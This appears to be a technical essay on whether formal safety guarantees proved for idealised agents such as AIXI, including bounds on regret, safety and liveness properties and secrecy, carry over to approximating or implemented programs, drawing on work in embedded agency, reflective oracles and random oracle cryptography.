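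A guarantee can be true and still be too weak to use. In a medical example from Edalat and colleagues, between 1% and 5% of people have a disease, and a test detects 85% to 95% of cases but gives a false positive for 1% to 10% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is between 7.9% and 83.3%. Using the midpoints of the three ranges gives 33.6%, which is precise but arbitrary. The interval is correct, but a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 50% can't use it to decide whether to treat. Outer approximation widens such intervals further. If the range of fault probabilities grew to cover 0 to 1, the risky action's guarantee would be 0, and the agent would prefer a safe action that yields 0.01.

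An outer set also protects only against possibilities that the ideal set was meant to contain. If the true fault probability is 0.7, the risky action earns 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 guaranteed by the ideal set or the 0.4 guaranteed by the outer set. Both guarantees hold only for probabilities in their sets, and neither set includes 0.7. Appel and Kosoy argue that their assumption is much weaker and more realistic than the usual one, because it requires only that some set in the class contain the environment's behaviour, not that a model describe it exactly. Larger sets are more likely to contain that behaviour but give weaker guarantees.

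Their regret bounds make the trade-off less severe, because a developer can include both narrow and wide sets in the class. If the narrow set is false but the wide one is true, the agent gets the wide set's guarantee, minus the regret. If both are false, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Data alone can't settle whether a set is large enough. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem in which each hypothesis lists the outcomes that are possible in a given situation. Kosoy points out that a learner may never find the complete list, because an adversary can avoid some of the outcomes. Under her criterion, a prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing outside the true list, so a learner can succeed with a list that is too short. A guarantee computed from such a list may fail, as the inner range of fault probabilities did, the first time the environment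 produces an outcome it has so far avoided. To rule that out, the developer needs grounds beyond the data for the limits of the set, such as the assumed limit on how fast methane can rise in the mine.

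## When the environment contains the program

An agent's developer also needs reasons beyond the data for a more basic assumption, that the world affects the program only through its percepts and responds only to its actions. Every refinement claim involves such choices about which features of the program count as observable and what the surroundings may do to it.

### What the environment may observe and change

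*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines an environment as a function that takes the history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next percept. AIXI's environments take the same inputs, so the agent can affect what happens only through its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) adds that AIXI assumes its own policy is fixed, whatever happens in the environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who acts only by pressing buttons and whom the game cannot rewrite.

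A real computer also takes time, draws power, gives off heat, and keeps data in memory that other software may read or overwrite. Suppose programs P and Q compute the same policy, but P needs half a second per action and Q needs two seconds. A customer gives a reward of 1 for any answer within a second and 0 for a later one. P always earns 1 and Q always earns 0, yet both refine the same specifications because S mentions only actions. No function of the history and the action can produce both results, so no environment in AIXI's definition describes this customer.

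One could fix P and build its running time into the environment, since P's time after each history is a function of the history. The result is an ordinary environment in which every action earns 1. But it is correct only for programs as fast as P, so the developer can't learn what a different program would earn from a theorem about the best policy in that environment.

Some interference also fits the definition. If the cable between a computer and its robot breaks, the program's actions stop having any effect. This fits because AIXI's class includes environments that ignore actions from some step onwards. The tile in AIXIjs that set every later reward to the maximum fits too, because it changed only percepts. But if a fault overwrites the program's memory so that the program takes action β forever, its actions no longer come from the policy the developer verified. The code would then lose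 every guarantee, even if it had matched AIXI's actions until the fault.

### AIXI is missing from its own class

Even a perfectly isolated AIXI could face an environment outside the class it considers. That class contains only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI is itself harder to compute than they are. Suppose an environment contains a second AIXI and passes each agent's moves to the other as percepts. If this environment were lower semicomputable, a program could compute the second AIXI's next move by raising its lower bounds on the probability of each possible percept until one passed 1/2. By the diagonal argument, no program can do this. The environment therefore has no weight in ξ, and the theorems about AIXI learning to predict its environment do not cover this case.

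Enlarging the class is difficult because the best response to the policies in the enlarged class may fall outside it. Game theorists say a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players will actually do. Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Let the class contain every policy that cooperates until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. For any prior over this class, the best response is also in the class. If we add the policy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that adding this response changes the other player's beliefs and hence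 its best response, so the same problem arises again.

Programs with a budget have the same problem on a smaller scale. AIXItl takes far more steps per cycle than it allows any candidate program, so no candidate can predict a second AIXItl by running it. Kosoy introduced credal sets partly because of this mismatch between an agent and its hypotheses. But an environment that contains a copy of a program is still computable, so it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI could therefore learn to predict the program, even though the program can't simulate its own copy.

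### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a fixed kind in one step. An oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs but not programs that use that oracle, so it doesn't help here. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle.

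A question consists of a randomised program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T, run on x with the oracle available, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues give these rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, it answers no.
- Otherwise it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

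The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. When r is below 1/2, T outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require the oracle to always answer yes. When r is above 1/2, they require it to always answer no. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because T then outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither of the first two rules applies.

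The third rule also covers programs that may never answer. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the answers switch at a single cutoff, perhaps 0.4. A program can find this cutoff by repeatedly halving the range and treat it as T's probability of outputting 1. The oracle therefore divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so their probabilities sum to 1.

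Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists but did not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues later described a search that converges to one:

1. List all possible questions. At stage k, consider tables that assign each of the first k questions a probability of yes, in multiples of 2^(−k). For k = 3 there are 9³ = 729 such tables.
2. Test a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps each, with the table in place of the oracle. Reject it if the outputs so far already violate a rule.
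3. If the table passes, extend it to k + 1 questions with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

A rounded version of a true reflective oracle passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search goes back to any given stage only finitely often, and the probability for each question converges. No program can compute when the search will go back for the last time. This oracle is therefore limit computable but not computable.

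### What the oracle adds, and what it leaves out

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without detecting a tie. Suppose α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.4. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and takes α if the answer is yes. If the actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way. Either answer is acceptable because S allows both actions.

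An exactly optimal agent that uses a limit-computable oracle has limit-computable action probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown this for AIXI. They call reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

The agent's hypotheses are the environments that randomised programs can produce with the oracle's help. This class contains every computable environment, the Bayesian mixture over the class, and environments that contain other reflective agents. A reflective agent therefore gives positive weight to a world with another reflective agent in it. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to fill a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, whose convergence argument assumes that the agent's own policy is among those it considers possible. They construct a class for which this is true.

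Good predictions do not guarantee good play. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Leike and colleagues describe priors under which player 1 repeats α, α, β forever while player 2 always plays α. Player 2 wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win them all by repeating β, β, α. It never tries this because its prior makes it very likely that any departure from its policy leads to zero reward forever. The example requires that the players not know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who know which infinitely repeated game they are playing eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. For unknown games, both papers prove a similar result for Thompson sampling.

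Reflective agents have other drawbacks as targets for code besides the usual one that running code never reaches the limit. A specification has to name the oracle, because oracles differ in how they divide missing probability, and some are not even limit computable. All the agents also have to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real players.

The last drawback is that a valid refinement can break the equilibrium. In one round of matching pennies at equilibrium, each player picks a side with probability 1/2. Both sides are then worth the same to player 1, so its specification allows either. A developer who replaces player 1's random choice with "always heads" has refined the specification exactly. But player 2 can now win every time with tails, so the two policies are no longer in equilibrium. The equilibrium theorem depends on how the oracle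 randomises, which a list of allowed actions doesn't record. For the theorem to hold for the code, the specification must include the probabilities.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter also study joint AIXI, a simpler approach that needs no oracle. It applies M to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it treats its own actions as data that some program might have generated. They test it on an environment that returns each action as the next percept. AIXI gives this environment a positive weight, so the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts never falls below that weight. They show that the corresponding probability for joint AIXI falls to 0 on some sequence of actions.

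Rescaling M's predictions to sum to 1 fixes this for deterministic environments, but whether it also works for random ones is an open question. The harmful sequence of actions can't be computable. A deterministic program in the copying environment can't cause the failure, because it produces a computable history and M learns to predict every such history. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI's own actions cause it.

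Meulemans and colleagues develop self-prediction much further, with agents that have beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator 0. If an agent treats the other's move as independent of its own, defecting earns 0.4 more when the other cooperates and 0.2 more when the other defects. If it expects the copy to match its choice with probability 0.9, cooperating earns an expected 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and defecting earns an expected 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Specifications based on these two calculations allow opposite actions, and a developer who deploys many copies of one program has to choose between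 them.

To ensure that the agents' hypotheses include universes with agents like themselves, Meulemans and colleagues define a reflective universal inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, and prove that it exists. But they explicitly leave out the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, so their framework does not cover the overwritten memory either. Wyeth and Hutter mention a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that does cover it, in which the agent is only bits on the environment's tape, but they doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It would also be hard to use as a basis for refinement, since no program can guarantee its next action if the environment may rewrite it at any time.

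### Is AIXI still a usable target?

Critics can argue that embedded agency disqualifies AIXI, because every physical agent violates the assumptions behind the theorems about AIXI. AIXI may even recommend actions that violate them. When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that it will choose the best available action at every later step. Suppose an action earns a high reward now but overheats the agent's processor and corrupts its program. AIXI can represent the damage as a change in the world, such as an end to all reward, but not as a change in how it will choose. A program that refined AIXI's specification would have the same limitation.

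By contrast, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal agent in an arbitrary computable environment. That description takes the boundary between agent and environment for granted. A defender can make the boundary explicit with Smith and Fidge's form "if A, then P", where A is the assumption that the world affects the program only through percepts and the program affects the world only through actions. The engineer is then responsible for making A true.

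An agent can be part of its environment and still have a clear boundary. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues consider agents inside a simulated world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell's next state depends on its own state and its eight neighbours. They prove that if only an agent's designated inputs affect its internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on an ordinary, partly hidden environment.

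The condition is hard to meet. Even for a single step, the developer of a square agent of 100 by 100 cells would have to count all 404 neighbouring cells as inputs. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent follows some policy. A stray pattern that hits the square counts as an input, and it may scramble the program inside. The developer must therefore also prove that no input the environment can produce will scramble the program.

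Engineers can close some routes across the boundary. If a program always finishes within 0.8 seconds, releasing every action at exactly one second hides its running time. Write-protected memory can keep other software from changing the program. These protections have to withstand every sequence of actions the specification allows, including any that reach the agent's own hardware. That is realistic for a program that can only make moves in a simulated board game. If an agent can run arbitrary commands on the computer that hosts it, A is false, and the conditional theorem guarantees nothing about that agent.

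## Which kinds of safety property carry over

Suppose we can prove that an ideal agent never opens a certain valve and that it loses at most 1% of the achievable reward. Both are safety guarantees in the everyday sense, but they have different logical forms. Even when the boundary between agent and environment holds, a guarantee's form largely determines whether it is also true of the code.

### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

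*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, called an execution. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. For an agent, an execution is an infinite sequence of actions and percepts, and its finite prefixes are called histories.

A property P is a *safety property* if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates P. "The agent never opens the valve" is an example, because once the agent has opened it, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

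A property P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued so that the whole execution is in P. "The agent eventually returns to its charger" is an example, because the agent could still return however long it has stayed away, so no finite history shows a violation.

The formal meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one. "The agent eventually shuts down after someone presses the button" is formally a liveness property, even though it sounds like a safety guarantee. Adding a deadline, such as "within five steps", makes it a safety property, because any history in which the deadline passes without a shutdown is a violation.

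Some properties combine safety and liveness, such as "the agent stays in its dock until an operator releases it, and an operator eventually does". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P, which in the example is "the agent does not leave before its release". The liveness part excludes only the executions that satisfy the safety part but not P, which in the example are those in which the agent waits forever.

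Other guarantees can't be checked one execution at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a mean response time of at most one second over all executions. A system with three possible executions, with response times of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.1 seconds, meets this limit because the mean is 0.9 seconds, but a system with only the third execution would not. The paper defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of executions, where each inner set contains all the executions of one acceptable system. Limits on probabilities or expected values are also hyperproperties, since they depend on how likely each execution is.

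### Secrecy under exact refinement

A program that refines a specification has every property shared by all the executions the specification allows, so exact refinement preserves both safety and liveness properties. Preserving liveness depends on the requirement that the program always answer, because a program that hangs satisfies the safety property of never opening the valve but violates the liveness property of eventually returning to its charger.

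Hyperproperties do not always carry over to a refinement. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so it satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret". A second system that always outputs h refines the first, because it does only what the first may do, but it reveals the secret every time.

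The same could happen with an agent that must publish a 0 or a 1 after reading a confidential medical record. If the specification allows either bit after every history, the allowed bits are the same for every patient. But a program that publishes 1 for patients with a certain disease and 0 for everyone else refines the specification exactly.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of executions is acceptable, so is every smaller set drawn from it. A limit on mean response time is not subset-closed, because removing the two fast executions raises the mean from 0.9 to 2.1 seconds. Generalized noninterference, a secrecy policy, is not subset-closed either. For any two executions, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and a refinement may remove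 the third.

Observational determinism, a stricter secrecy policy, is subset-closed. It requires that executions that look alike to a public observer at the start keep looking alike, whatever the secrets are. Two executions are enough to show a violation, and removing executions can't create such a pair. The system that chooses freely between 0, 1 and h already fails this policy, because it may output either 0 or 1. A specification that meets the policy must fully determine the public output.

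A developer can check observational determinism by running two copies of a system with the same public inputs and different secrets. The requirement that their public outputs never differ is an ordinary safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same reduction works with k copies for any hyperproperty whose violations show in at most k finite executions. In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic instead strengthen the refinement relation so that an implementation may leak a secret only if the specification also leaks it.

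Theorems about ideal agents often avoid the difficulty because they apply to each allowed policy separately. It arises when a theorem is about the whole set of allowed behaviours, or about a particular way of randomizing among them, as in the matching-pennies equilibrium.

### Limits preserve the first n steps

Let π_1, π_2, ... be deterministic programs that approximate an ideal policy π, so that after each history their choices eventually settle on π's choice. Suppose π never does X in its first n steps. Only finitely many histories are that short, so, as in the chain for AIXI, every program from some π_k on agrees with π on all of them. These programs don't do X in their first n steps either.

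In general, no program can compute how late that stage is, even if the ideal policy is very simple. Let π_k do X at step n if program n halts after exactly k steps of computation, and a harmless action Y otherwise. Each π_k is computable, because it runs program n for only k steps. A program halts at most once, so for each n, at most one π_k does X at step n. The limit therefore always does Y.

Suppose a program could compute, for each n, a stage K(n) such that no π_k with k ≥ K(n) does X in the first n steps. If program n has not halted after K(n) steps, it never will, because halting at a later step k would make π_k do X at step n. Running program n for K(n) steps would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program computes K.

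A guarantee with no time limit may hold for the limit policy but fail for every program in the sequence that converges to it. Suppose π_k does X at step k and Y at all other steps. After any given history, at most one of these programs does X and the rest do Y, so the limit policy never does X. The programs converge to the limit even under the program-length metric that Boiten and Derrick recommend for safety analysis. Exposing the difference between π_k and the limit policy takes k steps after initialisation, so the distance between them is 2^(−(k+1)), which is less than 10^(−30) for k = 100.

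The opposite inference, from the approximations to the ideal, is valid. If no program in a converging sequence ever does X, the limit never does X. Otherwise the limit would do X after some finite history, and all sufficiently late programs in the sequence would do the same. In Alpern and Schneider's topological account, executions are close when they share a long beginning, and the safety properties are exactly the closed sets, which contain the limit of every converging sequence of their members. A developer, however, needs to infer the safety of the approximations from the safety of the ideal.

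Only some liveness properties carry over. Suppose the ideal agent returns to its charger at least once, whatever percepts it receives. Then there is a number n such that it always returns within n steps. Otherwise, arbitrarily long percept sequences would keep it away, and because each step has only finitely many possible percepts, some infinite sequence would keep it away forever. Sufficiently late approximations agree with the ideal agent for the first n steps, so they return too. But if the ideal agent keeps returning forever, every approximation may still eventually stop. For example, the kth program could return regularly until step k and never afterwards.

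A discounted starting value is easier to preserve because it depends almost entirely on the early steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the first 459 steps carry just over 99% of the total weight. A program that agrees with the ideal policy for those steps therefore has a starting value within 0.01 of the ideal's, whatever it does later.

### A small loss of value can hide a disaster

An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step up to and including the one in which an irrecoverable failure occurs, and nothing afterwards. A safe action carries no risk of failure, so the best achievable value is 1. A risky action gives the same immediate reward but causes the failure with probability p.

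A policy that always takes the risky action has a value V that satisfies

V = (1 − γ) + γ(1 − p)V.

The first term is the reward for the current step, and the second is the value of continuing if the agent survives. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The policy is ε-optimal as long as V is at least 1 − ε, which is true when

p ≤ ε(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − ε)).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the largest permitted p is about 1.02 in 10,000. The policy's value is the same after every history without a failure, and every policy has value 0 after a failure, so this policy is ε-optimal after every history. It has about a 1% chance of failing within 100 steps, but about a 64% chance within 10,000 steps.

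A tolerance of 0.01 allows even worse policies if the developer applies it in one of the weaker ways discussed earlier:

| What must hold with ε = 0.01 | A policy that meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| ε-optimality after every history | a 0.0102% risk at every step, or 64% within 10,000 steps |
| every action inside S_ε | a 1.01% risk at every step, or 64% within 100 steps |
| ε-optimality at the start | certain failure at step 459 |

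The policy in the second row has a value of only 0.5, because its small losses accumulate within the ε/(1 − γ) bound.

The disaster reduces the expected value so little because discounting gives the distant future very little weight. Reducing ε helps over a fixed period. To keep the chance of failure within 10,000 steps to 1%, the developer would need an ε of about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. But no positive ε rules the failure out forever, because a constant risk per step, however small, eventually leads to failure with probability 1.

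A policy can also satisfy a bound on value and still fail a liveness property. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 once, by returning to its charger, and no other reward. At γ = 0.99, that reward has a normalised value of 0.01, so a policy that never returns is 0.01-optimal after every history.

A guarantee about the ideal agent's expected value carries over to the code if the code's value is known to be close to the ideal agent's. If the ideal agent is guaranteed an expected value of at least 0.9 in some environment, and the code is 0.01-optimal there, the code's expected value is at least 0.89. A guarantee that the agent never does X carries over only if the developer also knows how much doing X would reduce expected value.

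### The action gap

Define the action gap of X after a history h as

Δ(h) = V*(h) − V*(hX),

the value an ideal agent loses by taking X once and acting optimally from then on. If Δ(h) is greater than ε after every history, X is never in S_ε(h). A program that always acts inside S_ε then never takes X, no matter how long it runs. An ε-optimal policy that randomises may still take X, but with probability at most ε/Δ(h) after each history, because it loses at least Δ(h) whenever it does.

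In the example, an action that causes the failure with certainty has a value of 0.01, the reward for the current step. Its gap is 0.99, so S_0.01 excludes it. The risky action with p = 0.000102 has a gap of γp, about 0.0001, or a hundredth of the tolerance. The gap condition therefore excludes blatant hazards but not small risks that a program takes repeatedly, unless ε is very small.

(If X is one recognisable action, a developer can simply program the code to refuse it, and doesn't need a theorem about the ideal. The gap matters more when the dangerous action depends on the circumstances, so that no simple filter can identify it.)

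For AIXI, no action has a gap after *every* history. For any action X, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 at each step as long as the agent has always taken X, and ξ gives this environment a positive weight w. If the agent always takes X and always receives 1, the probability that ξ assigns to these percepts never rises as the history grows and never falls below w, so it converges to a positive number. The conditional probability that the rewards will continue forever therefore tends to 1. For any ε > 0, the value of taking X is eventually within ε of 1, the maximum, so X is in S_ε.

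The developer could require a gap only after histories in which the agent has not yet taken X. This would prevent the first X, and hence all of them. It also avoids the counterexample, but proving that the gap exists may still be impossible.

On the universal machine from Leike and Hutter's undecidability proof, let X be the action β, which is right if program n halts and wrong, with a gap of at least 1/8, if it runs forever. Suppose a sound formal theory, with proofs that a program can check, could prove this gap whenever program n runs forever. Running program n alongside a search for the proof would then solve the halting problem, because exactly one of the two would finish. So for every such theory, there are gaps of at least 1/8 that it can't prove. Running the code for longer doesn't help, because certifying a gap requires an upper limit on the value of X, and the approximations of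 AIXI provide no useful computable upper limit in general.

In a known computable environment, a planner can certify a gap by calculating the value of X and the best value, each to within 0.001. If the calculated values differ by more than ε + 0.002, the true gap is greater than ε. A developer can also prove a gap by hand for a restricted class of environments, such as those in which X always ends all reward. With an outer credal set, a developer can obtain a true lower bound on value without knowing any gap, but that bound alone does not exclude X.

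### Violations that an efficient test can detect

Suppose a program is computationally indistinguishable from an ideal system, and the ideal system causes X within n steps with probability at most q. A test can run either system in the environment for n steps and check whether X occurs. If simulating the environment and checking for X both fit within the test's polynomial budget, the test must detect X with almost the same probability for both systems. The program therefore causes X within n steps with probability at most q plus a negligible amount.

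A developer could use this rule for an agent that explores at random. Suppose the ideal version chooses its exploratory actions with truly random bits, and the code chooses them with a secure pseudorandom generator that has a secret seed. If the rest of the agent and the environment are efficient to simulate, the code is at most negligibly more likely than the ideal version to break a piece of equipment within a million steps. If it were noticeably more likely, counting the breakages would be an efficient way to tell the generator from true randomness.

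A property is a safety property if any violation can be shown by a finite history. The transfer rule also requires that the history be short and the check fast. The generator with a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output shows why. The probability that a truly random string of that length is one of the generator's possible outputs is at most 2^(−999,744). The property "the string is not a possible output of the generator" therefore almost always holds for the ideal and always fails for the code, but no efficient test can detect the violation.

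For the same reason, a property of the form "never X" carries over only for a number of steps within the budget. The rule does not cover a failure that first occurs after 2^100 steps, or a requirement that an action happen infinitely often.

A program that is only the best within its resource limits provides weaker safety guarantees. If it scores at least as high as every other program on the same machine, and one of those is known to score 0.9, then it also scores at least 0.9. But it may do X often even if that other program never does, as long as X doesn't lower the score.

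### When an attacker has the code

The transfer rule also assumes that nobody who interacts with the program can see its secret seed. Many cryptographic applications need a public function that everyone can compute, and in those cases the rule fails even when a violation is easy to detect.

A random oracle is an ideal public function that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever anyone repeats it. In Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway's method, the designer first proves that a scheme is secure when all parties, including the attacker, can query a random oracle, and then replaces the oracle with a hash function, an ordinary program whose outputs look random. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (2002), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi prove that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with the random oracle but insecure with every program that could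 replace it.

A simple version of their argument works against one fixed hash function f with 256-bit outputs. Someone who holds a secret receives a message m, queries the oracle on m, and reveals the secret if the answer equals f(m). A random oracle returns f(m) with probability 2^(−256), so the secret is almost certainly safe. If the designer replaces the oracle with f, the answer always equals f(m), so any message reveals the secret.

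The scheme can still contain a trap even if designers choose the function at random from a large family after the scheme is fixed. Let s be the public description of the chosen function f_s. The holder of the secret treats each message x as the description of a function in the family, computes that function's output on x, and reveals the secret if the oracle gives the same answer on x. With a random oracle, the two values again almost never match. When f_s replaces the oracle, the attacker sends s. The holder and the replacement then both compute f_s(s), so the values match and the holder reveals the secret.

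This trap works for one family. To cover every family, Canetti and colleagues have the attacker also specify the family in the message. The holder would then have to run an arbitrary program, which might take longer than any fixed polynomial limit. The attacker therefore attaches a short proof, of a type Silvio Micali developed, that the computation gives the claimed result. The holder can check this proof quickly.

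The obstacle is that the attacker knows s, not the resources needed to detect the leak, which are small. Anyone who knows s can calculate f_s(s), see that the function's answer matches, and so distinguish the function from a random oracle. Canetti and colleagues point out that a pseudorandom function with a secret seed would be a sound replacement, but a trusted party would have to keep the seed and answer everyone's queries. They add that their attacker doesn't have to understand the code, because the attack requires only that the function have a short description that can serve as its own input.

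For agents, the corresponding danger arises when the environment contains a copy of the agent's code. A proof may show that nobody can efficiently distinguish the agent from the ideal by its actions alone. That proof does not cover an adversary who can run the copy in advance and search for a history that makes the agent fail. If other people can obtain the code, the developer has to prove indistinguishability against tests that can use it, and no program passes such tests when the ideal is a random oracle.

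### Are the counterexamples contrived?

Canetti and colleagues show how to change almost any scheme so that it reveals its key when given a description of its own hash function, without making it less secure in the ideal setting. A security proof in that setting therefore isn't enough to show that a secure implementation exists. They call their schemes "unnatural", and no sensible designer would build one. They don't claim that the schemes people use are insecure.

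The three disagreed about the practical consequences and published separate conclusions. Ran Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction for analysing security, but a good initial setting for designing a protocol. Oded Goldreich compared a proof with a random oracle to a sanity check, which can expose some bad designs but can't show that the remaining ones are good. Shai Halevi regarded the method as a useful engineering tool and preferred to base standards on schemes that have such proofs.

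Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The Random Oracle Model*, defend the method more strongly. They argue there is no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They also give examples of protocols that gained new weaknesses when designers changed them to avoid random oracles. This is a good reason not to abandon a practical method for a worse one, but it doesn't supply the missing general rule for carrying a proof from the oracle to a program.

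Later work found less artificial failures. Canetti and colleagues cite Jesper Nielsen's result on non-committing encryption, a natural cryptographic task. A protocol can perform it securely with a random oracle, but no protocol can do so without one. Nielsen's result is stronger in one respect than their theorem, because it rules out every way of performing the task securely without the oracle, including those that do more than replace the oracle with a program.

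*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a common way to make interactive proofs non-interactive. In an interactive proof, the prover must answer random challenges from a verifier. The transformation replaces these challenges with the outputs of a hash function, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. With a random oracle in place of the hash function, a cheating prover has almost no chance of success. The paper shows that with a concrete hash function the transformation fails for GKR, a standard and widely studied proof protocol. It describes all earlier counterexamples as contrived, because their protocols were designed to make the transformation fail.

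Commentators disagree about how much this changes. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls such ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* welcomes the result as theory but doubts that it will lead to practical attacks. It calls the new situations slightly less weird but still highly contrived.

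Contrived counterexamples are enough to refute a general transfer rule. But they are little evidence of how often a particular transfer fails, so a developer may still justify that transfer for a specific agent and environment. The justification has to rely on some property of the agent, such as a secret seed or an action gap, in addition to the proof for the ideal.

### The relations compared

The guarantee is proved for every policy the ideal specification allows. The table covers deterministic programs, and its last column also allows programs with a secret random seed. That column assumes that the environment can be simulated efficiently and has no access to the seed.

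| Guarantee about the ideal | Exact refinement | Late stage of a limit | ε-optimal after every history | Indistinguishable within a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No X in the first n steps | holds | holds, but in general nobody can compute how late the stage must be | holds if the gap of X exceeds ε | holds up to a negligible chance if a fast test detects X |
| Never X | holds | can fail at every stage | holds if the gap of X exceeds ε | covers only as many steps as the budget allows |
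| Y at least once, whatever the percepts | holds | holds | can fail if Y is worth at most ε | holds up to a negligible chance if the ideal does Y within the budget |
| Y infinitely often | holds | can fail at every stage | can fail | not covered |
| Expected value at least v at the start | holds | holds to within any chosen margin | at least v − ε | holds up to a negligible loss if a fast test can add up the rewards |
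| Public actions that never depend on a secret | holds if the proof covers each policy; can fail if only the set of allowed actions is the same for every secret | holds for the first n steps only | can fail if the leak costs at most ε | holds against observers within the budget |

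## Published safety theorems, tested one by one

Researchers have proved most of these kinds of guarantees for particular ideal agents. A developer should check how firmly a guarantee holds for the ideal agent before asking whether it carries over to code. Two results about AIXI give reason for doubt.

### AIXI follows almost any policy on some machine

The choice of universal machine matters far more for AIXI than for M's predictions, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove. Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ, and a small number c, such as 0.01. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Then

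ξ′ = ½ν + (c/2)ξ

is also a universal mixture, because it gives positive weight to every environment that ξ does. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights, and ν's share of the weight stays at about 99%. Any departure from π is worth at most c/(1 + c), or 0.0099, so π's action is the only optimal one as long as ξ values π at more than 0.01. With such a prior, AIXI can stay forever on a slot machine that rarely pays.

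This result also holds for approximations. If π is worth 0.5, every other action has a gap of at least 0.49, so a program that stays inside S_0.4 must also follow π, even when π opens the valve.

For a finite lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine with the opposite fault. It uses m extra random bits to scramble the agent's m actions before they reach the environment. The actions then don't affect the expected rewards, so S allows all of them, and every program that always outputs an action refines AIXI exactly.

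A claim that some code refines AIXI for *some* universal machine therefore guarantees almost nothing. Requiring a natural machine, meaning one that can simulate a standard reference machine, and be simulated by it, after reading a short prefix, would not always exclude the dogmatic machine. With c = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the reference machine. The reference machine needs a prefix describing π to simulate the dogmatic machine, but π can be as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that this test only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

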